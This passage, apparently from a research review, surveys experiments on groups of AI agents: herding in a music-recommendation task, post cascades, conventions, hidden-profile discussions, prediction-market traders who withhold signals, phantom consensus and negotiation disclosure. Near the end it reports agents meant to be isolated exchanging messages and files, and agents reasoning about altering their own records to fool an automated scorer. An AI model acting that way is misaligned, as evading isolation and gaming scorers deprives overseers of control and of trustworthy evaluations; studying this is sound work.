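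- one independent world of 1,440 agents, who saw nothing about earlier choices
- eight weak-influence worlds of 720 agents each, who saw how many recommendations every song had received so far
- eight strong-influence worlds of 720 agents each, who saw the same counts with the most recommended songs at the top of the list

That makes 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in all. Every recommendation raised the song's count before the next agent's turn.

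A song's share of the recommendations in the independent world measures its appeal. Divergence measures how far the shares in an influence world differ from these. It is a weighted average of the natural logarithm of the ratio between each song's share in the influence world and its share in the independent world. Each song's weight is its share in the influence world. The divergence is zero if the two sets of shares are the same. If two songs each get half of the recommendations in the independent world, but one gets 90 per cent in an influence world, the divergence is about 0.37.

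Unpredictability is the difference between a song's shares in two influence worlds, averaged over all songs and all pairs of these worlds. If the same unappealing song became a hit in every influence world, divergence would be high but the outcome would be perfectly predictable.

Seeing the counts raised both measures in all 13 models. Average divergence was about nine times as high as among the people in the original Music Lab under weak influence, and about four times as high under strong influence. Under strong influence, a song's share differed between two worlds by an average of 2.4 percentage points, more than the average song's share of 2.1 per cent. The average difference between random halves of the independent world was only 0.3 points.

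Hashemi and colleagues also asked what best predicted a song's later success. The table shows how closely a song's share correlated with its appeal, and how closely its share among later agents correlated with its share among the first 30. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match.

| Population | Match with appeal, weak influence | Match with appeal, strong influence | Match with first 30, weak influence | Match with first 30, strong influence |
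|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Average of five reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Average of eight other models | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

When influence was strong, the first 30 agents running Gemma 3 4B, one of Google's small open models, determined the result almost completely, and the songs' appeal hardly mattered. But a result that closely matches the first 30 agents' choices doesn't always mean that an error has spread. GPT-5's early agents seem to have recommended mostly appealing songs, so later agents could agree with them and still choose well.

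### Whether the agents corrected early errors

To test for correction, Hashemi and colleagues compared the earlier and later halves of each world, as van de Rijt had done. Among people, popularity had moved closer to appeal in 15 of 16 worlds. Among AI agents, it moved closer in some worlds and further away in others, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. The AI populations therefore showed no consistent correction, although a longer run might have produced some. There was also less to correct in models where popularity had stayed close to appeal in the first half.

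Early leads may last partly because each agent reads only four songs. A song that nobody picks can't gain recommendations, however good its lyrics are. Van de Rijt produced lasting errors among people by limiting their options in a similar way. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents read 12 songs instead of four, average divergence under strong influence fell by more than a third. But Music Lab participants sampled fewer than four songs on average, so the limit can't explain why people recovered and the AI agents didn't.

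Another possible explanation is that each population consisted of copies of one model. The agents had different musical tastes, but they may all have responded to the counts in much the same way, so none would have broken a cascade. Nobody has yet run this experiment with a mixture of models.

More capable models herded less. The researchers measured capability with an index of test scores on which Gemma 3 4B gets 1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the highest-scoring model in the study, gets 48. The rank correlation between this score and divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though with only 13 models the second figure could be due to chance. Most of the high-scoring models were also reasoning models, so it is unclear whether capability or reasoning explains the difference. Even the models that herded less did not reliably correct themselves.

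The comparison with people is approximate. People listened to songs and downloaded them for themselves, whereas the agents read lyrics and made recommendations to others. People could sample as many songs as they liked, and those under weak influence saw a grid instead of a list. People also tended to pick songs near the top of a randomly ordered list, which most of the models didn't do. Some of the human herding under strong influence may therefore have been a response to a song's position rather than its popularity. If so, people and AI agents differ more in how they respond to popularity than it appears.

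The agents also had no reward for accuracy, and the songs had no right answer, so an agent that followed the counts made no factual error. The study shows that early choices can determine a population's later ones. However, agents might pay less attention to popularity if they could check the answer and had a reason to get it right.

### Predicting a cascade from one agent's response

Researchers can easily measure how a single AI agent responds by asking it the same question hundreds of times. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) used such measurements to predict how political posts would spread through networks of 1,000 agents.

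All the agents ran the same small open model, Mistral 7B. A few randomly chosen agents shared a post at the start. Whenever more of the accounts an agent followed had shared the post, the agent learned how many had, for example 2 of 10, and decided whether to share it too. Agents had no memory of their earlier decisions and could not take back a post they had shared. The experiment shows how far a post spreads, but not whether agents would correct an error.

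The researchers asked the model 200 times for each combination of contacts and sharers, with up to 155 contacts, which took about two million queries per post. An agent that declines gets another chance to share when the next contact shares, so the probability that it has shared rises each time. Suppose it shares with a probability of 0.1 after one contact has shared, 0.4 after two and 0.8 after three. The probability that it has shared after the third contact is 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.2, or about 0.89.

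To predict a cascade, the researchers started with the proportion of agents who shared at first and calculated how likely agents with each number of contacts were to join them. They then repeated the calculation with the new, larger proportion until the proportion stopped growing. The predictions closely matched the full simulations, including how many initial sharers a post needed to reach most of the network. This match was expected because an agent's decision depended only on the post and the two numbers the researchers had measured, so the failure of simpler measurements is more informative.

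An agent's probability of sharing a post can vary widely even when the same fraction of its contacts have shared it, so a single curve relating the two would be too simple. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared, the probability was at most 0.01. When 20 of 100 had, it was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. Agents with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share once about 30 per cent of their contacts had, but agents with 152 contacts needed only about 10 per cent.

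Averaging these responses gives a misleading curve. In one kind of network, most agents have three to five contacts and a few have more than a hundred. Only 11 per cent of agents have ten or more contacts, but their responses make up 94 per cent of the average, because it gives every number of contacts equal weight, however many agents have it. The curve greatly overstates how willing typical agents are to share. It predicts that a tiny group of initial sharers can start a cascade, but in the simulations it took 6 to 15 per cent of all agents. Giving common numbers of contacts more weight doesn't remove the error.

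A fixed correction wouldn't work either, because the average curve can also underestimate a cascade. An agent with three contacts shared a post supporting the right to own a gun with a probability of 0.82 after one contact had shared it, but the average curve gave 0.45. In a sparse network, the curve therefore failed to predict a cascade that could start with fewer than 2 per cent of agents and reach nearly three-quarters of them.

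Baumann and Starnini tested only one model, one prompt and four posts. The prompt described each agent as a user trying to maximise engagement, and other instructions might make agents less willing to share. For agents that remember earlier exchanges, researchers would also have to measure how those memories change the response.

### Conventions and committed minorities

Memory can give a population a preference that its members don't have when tested individually. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli found this in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), using a game played by a population of 24 agents. They repeatedly paired agents at random. Both agents in a pair picked a letter from a list, and each gained 100 points if the letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see what had happened in its last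 five pairings.

When agents had ten letters to choose from, populations using three of the four models settled on a single letter by the fifteenth round. Those using Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. The agents' prompt described a game with one partner and didn't mention a wider population, so they reached a convention without common knowledge of it.

Which letter won depended partly on a preference that agents developed with experience. Llama 3.1 agents with no history chose M over Q 50.8 per cent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from even odds, yet all 40 of the model's populations settled on M. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85 per cent of the time, whereas an agent with the same history but the letters swapped chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. M therefore produced more matches, and agents almost always repeated a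 letter that had just matched. The effect was less clear in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose populations settled on M in 26 of 40 runs, which could plausibly be chance.

Ashery and colleagues then took populations that had settled on one letter and added committed agents, who always played the other. The table shows how many committed agents it took to overturn the convention.

| Model | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
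|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 10 of 24 | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

In a similar experiment with people, a committed minority of about 25 per cent was enough to convert the group. Among AI agents, the size of the minority needed depended on the model and on which letter the population was using. A single committed agent could convert a population of Llama 3 agents from Q to M, and populations of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q without any committed agents. Llama 2 agents kept using M until the committed agents outnumbered them two to one.

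Neither letter is a wrong answer, and agents who switched were right to, because matching their partners earned them points. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a minority could persuade AI agents to give up a correct belief. But if agents have a similar reason to agree on a factual answer, whether a few agents who insist on the truth succeed may depend on which answer the model tends towards.

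## From 2025: what AI agents share and what they leave unsaid

When agents copy each other, their choices stop revealing their own evidence, and the group loses it. In a conversation they could state that evidence, but they often don't. An agent may not think to mention a fact, or may benefit from withholding it. It may give up a correct judgment because it has misread what its peers think. Or the system's designers may have decided what each agent can see. The results can look the same, but the remedies differ, and since 2025 researchers have run separate experiments on each cause.

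### Facts that nobody brings up

A hidden profile is a group task in which the facts everyone shares favour a wrong option, and only the pooled information shows the right one. The psychologists Stasser and Titus introduced these tasks in 1985 to study human groups. Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) gave such tasks to groups of AI agents in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*.

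In one task, four agents choose where to send people in an emergency. All four know that a bridge leads to West City, which has hotels with supplies, and that a tunnel leads to East Town, which has shelter and volunteers. They also know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent has one further fact that the others lack:

- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
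- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire has blocked the supply truck.

The first two facts together suggest that the bridge will flood, and the last two suggest that fire has closed the tunnel. North Hill still has a driveway, so it is the right choice. But none of the four facts clearly rules out an option by itself, so an agent may not realise that its own fact matters.

Chance also makes the private facts less likely to come up. In this task each agent knows eight facts, seven shared and one private. If each agent mentions two at random, a given shared fact has a 68 per cent chance of coming up, because any of the four agents could mention it, while a given private fact has a 25 per cent chance. All four private facts come up only 0.4 per cent of the time. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, cite a 2012 meta-analysis which found that human groups,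 too, discuss shared facts much more than unshared ones.

Li and colleagues tested 15 models on 65 tasks. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly 80.7 per cent of the time, but groups whose members each had some of the facts did so only 30.1 per cent of the time, even after discussion. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the tasks, and the researchers kept only those that GPT-4.1 agents usually solved with all the facts and usually failed with only their own share. This selection guarantees a wide gap before discussion, but the agents could have closed it by talking.

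People have the same difficulty. On three of the tasks, human groups were right 13 per cent of the time before discussion and 39 per cent afterwards, compared with 60 per cent for people who had all the facts. The figures for GPT-4.1 were 1, 23 and 73 per cent. Discussion closed about half of the gap between the first and last figures for people, and less than a third for the model.

Models that reasoned well alone did not reliably do so in groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 67 per cent accuracy in groups and 98 per cent alone. Groups of GPT-5-Nano agents were no more accurate after talking than before.

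### Whether the agents fail to share or fail to reason

Li and colleagues varied the discussion in several ways on 18 of the tasks to find out whether groups fail because their members don't state their facts or because they can't combine them.

| What happened in the discussion | GPT-4.1 groups that chose correctly | Gemini 2.5 Flash groups that chose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Agents talked freely | 4% | 17% |
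| Another agent summarised what they had said after each round | 24% | 71% |
| Each agent gave one or two relevant facts per round and a reason to doubt the leading option | 80% | 73% |
| Each agent disclosed everything it knew in its first message | 93% | 98% |

The last row shows that the agents can combine the facts once they have them, so the main problem is that they don't share them. The third row is more useful in practice, because real agents may know far too much to disclose it all. Nobody told the agents in that row that their information differed. They only had to name some relevant facts and question the favourite before voting.

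These gains may be unusually large, because ordinary discussion went much worse on the 18 tasks than on the full set. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 55 per cent of the time on all 65 tasks, and GPT-4.1 was right 32 per cent of the time on the 58 tasks for four agents.

Asking agents to share information worked less well than making them share it. On three tasks, GPT-4.1 groups were right 23 per cent of the time with ordinary instructions, 37 per cent when told that their information differed, and 47 per cent when told to share everything. Longer discussions didn't improve accuracy, which was 23 per cent after 15 rounds and 13 per cent after 20, a difference small enough to be chance.

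Telling one of the four agents to argue against the others raised accuracy to 49 per cent for GPT-4.1 but lowered it from 89 to 31 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The Gemini agents were apparently sharing their facts well on those tasks until the dissenter disrupted them.

Larger groups did worse. Discussion raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven. The trend was not steady. Each group size also had different tasks, and each size above four had only five.

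### A controller that asks for evidence

Babu and colleagues tried to fix the problem with a controller that directs the conversation but doesn't answer the question. After each message, every agent reports its probabilities for the options. The controller combines these reports with measures of how repetitive, informative and long the discussion has been. It then chooses one of four instructions: challenge the leading option, explain a disagreement, give a new fact, or contribute concise evidence. The first two go to the agent whose probabilities differ most from the group's, and the other two go to the agent that has spoken least. At the end, the agents vote.

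On the tasks of Li and colleagues, averaged over 15 models, groups that simply took turns were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for a single agent with all the facts and 84 per cent for groups with the best controller, which followed fixed rules. Even with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in 2026, groups that took turns were right 43 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for the model with all the facts.

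Some of the gain may come from the prompts. Each agent's prompt had a separate heading for the facts that only that agent could see, so the agent knew which of its facts the others lacked. The agents in the original tests had to work this out for themselves, which is much of what makes a hidden profile hard. Unless the groups that took turns had the same headings, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the controller.

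The choice of speaker seems to matter less than the controller's instructions. When Babu and colleagues changed only the rule for choosing speakers, taking turns did about as well on one of their two measures and slightly worse on the other. This fits the earlier finding that agents shared much more when all of them had to name facts and question the favourite.

The controller also has a statistical guarantee, which applies to a score that rewards new evidence and penalises uncertainty, disagreement and repetition. In any given round, the controller's instruction will, with a chosen probability, improve this score almost as much as the best available instruction would. The guarantee doesn't cover whether the answer is correct. To enforce it, the system has to try out the alternatives before choosing one. On the 12 models tested both ways, the rule-based controller's accuracy was 83 per cent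 with this step and 82 per cent without it, so the guarantee contributed little to the improvement.

In a second set of tasks, having all the facts was sometimes not enough to choose correctly. Babu and colleagues generated travel-planning problems in which the right plan is the one that best satisfies several people's weighted preferences. Single agents that saw every preference chose correctly 37 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for groups that took turns and 67 per cent for groups with the best controller. Discussion can evidently help agents reason about facts as well as collect them.

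### Traders with a reason to keep quiet

The agents in a hidden profile all want the group to be right. A trader, by contrast, has a reason not to announce a fact, because she can profit from it until the price reflects it. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) puts AI agents in this position by having them trade in prediction markets.

Three agents each received private information about a yes-or-no question. They then took turns trading a security that paid 1 if the answer was yes and 0 if it was no, so its price served as the market's probability of yes. A trader who thought the price was too low could buy, which raised it. The others could then try to infer the buyer's information. Together, the agents always had enough information to determine the answer. Galanis used only separable securities, so with rational traders the price should approach the correct value even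 if they never talk to each other.

He compared four information structures, which differ in how much the traders must reason about each other. In the easy structure, each trader needs to work out only one other trader's signal. The medium and hard ones require more of this reasoning. The very hard one is a version of the muddy children puzzle in which each trader gets two signals.

| Information structure | Median probability the market gave to the correct answer |
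|---|---|
| Easy | almost 1 |
| Medium | almost 1 |
| Hard | 0.73 |
| Very hard | 0.5 |

The results come from 1,772 markets with eight models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. In the very hard structure, the typical price was no more informative than a coin toss. Galanis thinks the agents struggle when they need more than two levels of reasoning about each other, which is close to the limit found in experiments with people.

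The medians also leave out some very bad outcomes. Prices in the worst fifth of markets were so wrong that they made the average result very poor in every structure. Teams of more capable models made fewer of these extreme errors, but their typical market was not measurably better. Giving agents a summary of what had worked in earlier markets didn't help either.

### Whether the traders planned to deceive

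In some of the markets, Galanis let the agents post public messages. Each agent could also write private notes that only it would see in later rounds. An agent has left something out if its note states its signal but its public message doesn't. In 99 per cent of markets, the agents' public messages were on average shorter than their notes, and the two differed in meaning.

The gap alone is weak evidence of strategy, because anyone might write fuller notes for their own use than for other people. Galanis therefore looked at when agents revealed their signals. A trader who plans ahead should hide her signal while she can still profit from it and reveal it, if at all, once she has finished trading. At first glance, the agents seemed to do this. The markets lasted three, six or nine rounds, and truthful messages became more common in rounds 3, 6 and 9, when a market could end.

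Two checks suggest that the agents weren't planning ahead. In markets that lasted nine rounds, agents were still more truthful in rounds 3 and 6, even though they had more trading to do, and then became secretive again. And because the order of trading was fixed, the first two traders in a six-round market made their last trades in rounds 4 and 5, but they didn't become more truthful afterwards, when honesty could no longer reduce their profits. Telling agents to maximise their profits over all their future trades made no difference.

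Galanis concludes that the models matched a familiar pattern instead of reasoning back from the end of the game. But if one agent trades in each round, rounds 3, 6 and 9 always belong to the third trader, so the results may reflect that trader's position more than a sense that the game is ending.

Secrecy also doesn't seem to be the main reason prices were wrong. Agents withheld information in nearly all markets, yet the typical price in the two easier structures was almost perfect. Being able to send messages made no significant difference to accuracy. In the harder structures, messages could have helped a great deal, since three traders who honestly stated their signals would have known the answer at once. But the agents had a reason not to state them honestly, so they had to infer the answer from trades, which was too difficult for them.

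In April 2026 Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These stronger models did better in the three easier structures but not in the very hard one. In that structure, the earlier markets had settled at prices that strongly favored the wrong answer, while the new ones stayed near 0.5. A price near 0.5 doesn't reveal the answer, but it is less likely to mislead anyone who relies on it.

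### Misjudging what the others think

An agent may also stay silent because it wrongly thinks its peers disagree, as people do in pluralistic ignorance. Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Consensus*, looked for a similar pattern in AI agents.

They wrote 480 scenarios about matters such as hiring, content moderation and workplace safety. In each, four copies of a model had to decide whether to proceed, block the case or send it for review. The facts supported one answer. The researchers also wrote comments, attributed to the agents' peers, that hinted at a different answer without stating a vote. They tested each scenario under five conditions. The table gives the results for Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the nine models.

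| Condition | What the agent saw besides the scenario | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Private | Nothing | 78% |
| Observed public | Comments hinting at a wrong answer | 61% |
| Informed | The comments and the other agents' private decisions | 78% |
| Neutral public | Comments that hinted at nothing | 75% |
| Explicit vote | Open recommendations from peers | 66% |

The neutral comments did little harm, so the loss in the second row comes from the hints, not the extra text. For this model, hints did slightly more damage than open recommendations.

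Hints lowered the accuracy of all nine models. The accuracy of Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, fell the most, by 47.8 percentage points, from 77 to 29 per cent. In 47 per cent of that model's scenarios, at least three of the four agents had been right in private, but at most one was still right after reading the comments.

The researchers also asked agents what they thought the others had privately decided. Gemini 3.5 Flash agents were wrong about the majority view among the other three 77 per cent of the time, but they switched from the right answer to the one suggested by the hints in only 11 per cent of cases. A false belief about the group therefore doesn't by itself explain why agents abandon the right answer.

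When the researchers revealed the private decisions, accuracy returned almost exactly to its original level in most models. Qwen-2.5-7B went back up to 77 per cent. But Llama-3.1-8B, which had fallen from 73 to 60 per cent after the hints, fell further to 56 per cent.

This remedy works when most of the private decisions are right. An agent that simply follows the strongest sign of agreement would also recover, because the disclosed decisions usually point to the correct answer. If the majority had been wrong in private, the same disclosure could have led a correct minority to abandon its answer.

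The experiment also differs from Kuran's account of pluralistic ignorance, in which people create the misleading impression themselves by pretending to be content. Here, the researchers wrote the comments, and none of the agents had concealed anything. An agent that believed the comments was making a reasonable inference from false evidence. The results show that agents can give way to an apparent consensus, but not that they would produce one by themselves. Testing that would require the agents to write the comments their peers read.

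### How much the rules let agents see

Sometimes an agent lacks a fact because a designer withheld it, and this can be a good decision. In December 2025, Anthropic had its Claude models bargain for about seventy people, and the models closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total. A buyer's agent in such a market may need to be told that its client hopes to pay $500 but would go up to $1,000. If the seller's agent were told this too, it could hold out for $1,000.

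Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested how such disclosure affects the total gain from trade. They ran ten models in three kinds of market. Copies of the same model acted on all sides, each instructed to maximise its own gains. Every agent knew its own values or costs, and the researchers varied what it knew about the others.

| Market | Least information | Coarse information | Full information |
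|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents exchange two kinds of goods | Nothing about the other's values | Which good the other values more | The other's exact values |
| A buyer and a seller bargain over one item | Only the range of possible values and costs | Whether any price would benefit both | The other's exact value or cost |
| Three buyers and three sellers submit sealed prices | Nothing about the others' values | The order of the buyers' values and of the sellers' costs | Everyone's exact values and costs |

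Knowing the other agent's exact values can reduce the total gain from a trade, because an agent can then tell how much it can demand. Suppose Ann has two apples and Ben has two pears. Ann values an apple at 1 and a pear at 3, and Ben values an apple at 3 and a pear at 1. If they swap everything, each gains 4, for a total of 8. If Ann gives one apple for both pears, she gains 5 and Ben gains 1, for a total of 6.

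If Ann knows only that Ben prefers apples, demanding both pears for one apple is risky, because he may value two pears more than one apple and would then lose by accepting. Once she knows his exact values, she can see that he would gain from this trade, and she may hold out for it. Erdogan and colleagues describe a negotiation between two Claude Sonnet 5 agents in which coarse information led to an even swap with the highest possible total gain. With full information, one agent got two units for one, and the total gain was 75 per cent of the maximum.

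Across all markets, the effect depended on the model.

| Market and model | Result with coarse information | Result with full information |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange: GPT-6 Sol | 98% of possible gains | 91% |
| Exchange: GPT-5.1 | 97% | 88% |
| Exchange: Claude Sonnet 5 | 72% | 86% |
| Exchange: GPT-6 Luna | 69% | 79% |
| Sealed prices: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Sealed prices: Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 64% |
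| Sealed prices: Grok 4.7 | 97% | 62% |

In the exchange market, the two models that lost from full information had already found nearly the best trades with coarse information, so they could use the extra details only to claim a larger share. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 had missed many good trades, and the details also helped them find better ones. The one-sided deal between the Sonnet agents was therefore not typical of that model.

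In the market with sealed prices, agents who demand too much lose the whole gain from trade, because they can't revise their prices afterwards. Suppose a buyer values an item at 10 and it costs the seller 4. If the seller knows the buyer's value and asks for 9, while the buyer knows the seller's cost and offers 5, they don't trade and lose a possible combined gain of 6.

Erdogan and colleagues had two agents bargain over one item and scored the outcome from 0 for no deal to 1 for an equal split. Full information raised GPT-6 Sol's average from 0.71 to 0.83 but lowered Grok 4.7's from 0.71 to 0.17. Grok 4.7 proposed more balanced offers when it had full information, but it failed to turn them into deals.

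A person deciding alone can't lose by learning more, since she can ignore what she learns, but in a negotiation the other side also learns more and changes its demands. The study measures how well the agents do as a group, which may not be what each client wants. Ann would prefer full disclosure, even though it reduces the total, because she gains more from the lopsided trade.

### When agents share without knowing it

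Agents can also receive information that nobody meant them to have. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that in July 2026 about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. In the cases METR saw where agents reasoned about altering their own records, they aimed to fool an automated scorer, not people.

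Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, studied a much simpler case. They gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a shared store for intermediate results. The prompt presented the store as part of each agent's own workspace and mentioned no other agents.

Two of the agents each needed the other's result to finish. In one run, the first had to add up the digits of 861298, which gives 34, and the second had to add up the digits of 659838, which gives 39. The final answer was the product of the two sums, 1,326. Each agent saved its own sum under the label that its task used, then looked at the store again, found the missing sum and submitted the right answer.

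The researchers built the experiment twice, with a second researcher working from a written description and without the original code. When the two agents shared the store, both got the right answer in 49 of 50 runs in one version and 47 of 50 in the other. They never both got it right when each had a private store, which was the only difference between the conditions.

Success depended on an ordinary sentence in the prompt, "check your workspace again before submitting". When the prompt included it, at least one agent running GPT-6 Astra read another's entry in each of the 50 runs. Without it, this happened in 1 of 50 runs, in both versions of the experiment. The agents still looked at the store at the start, when it was empty, but not again after the others had written to it.

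Models also differed in how often they saved their intermediate results, from never to always. Once an entry was visible, agents read something another agent had written in 493 of 501 runs. The tasks made useful entries easy to recognise because the two agents' instructions used the same labels for the missing numbers. In a larger system, an agent might not know which entries were relevant.

An agent can use another agent's result without meaning to communicate. One agent in the pair explained that it was saving its number because the other half "has not been supplied", as a person might do in a notebook. An agent in this position also doesn't know to be wary of what it finds. In the same run, the other two agents, whose tasks were unrelated, both saved a result under the name "eighth_term". The second entry replaced the first, so the agent that had correctly written 52 later read 77. It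 had all the information needed to check the answer, so it noticed the mistake and submitted 52. The two agents that depended on each other could not check their answers this way.
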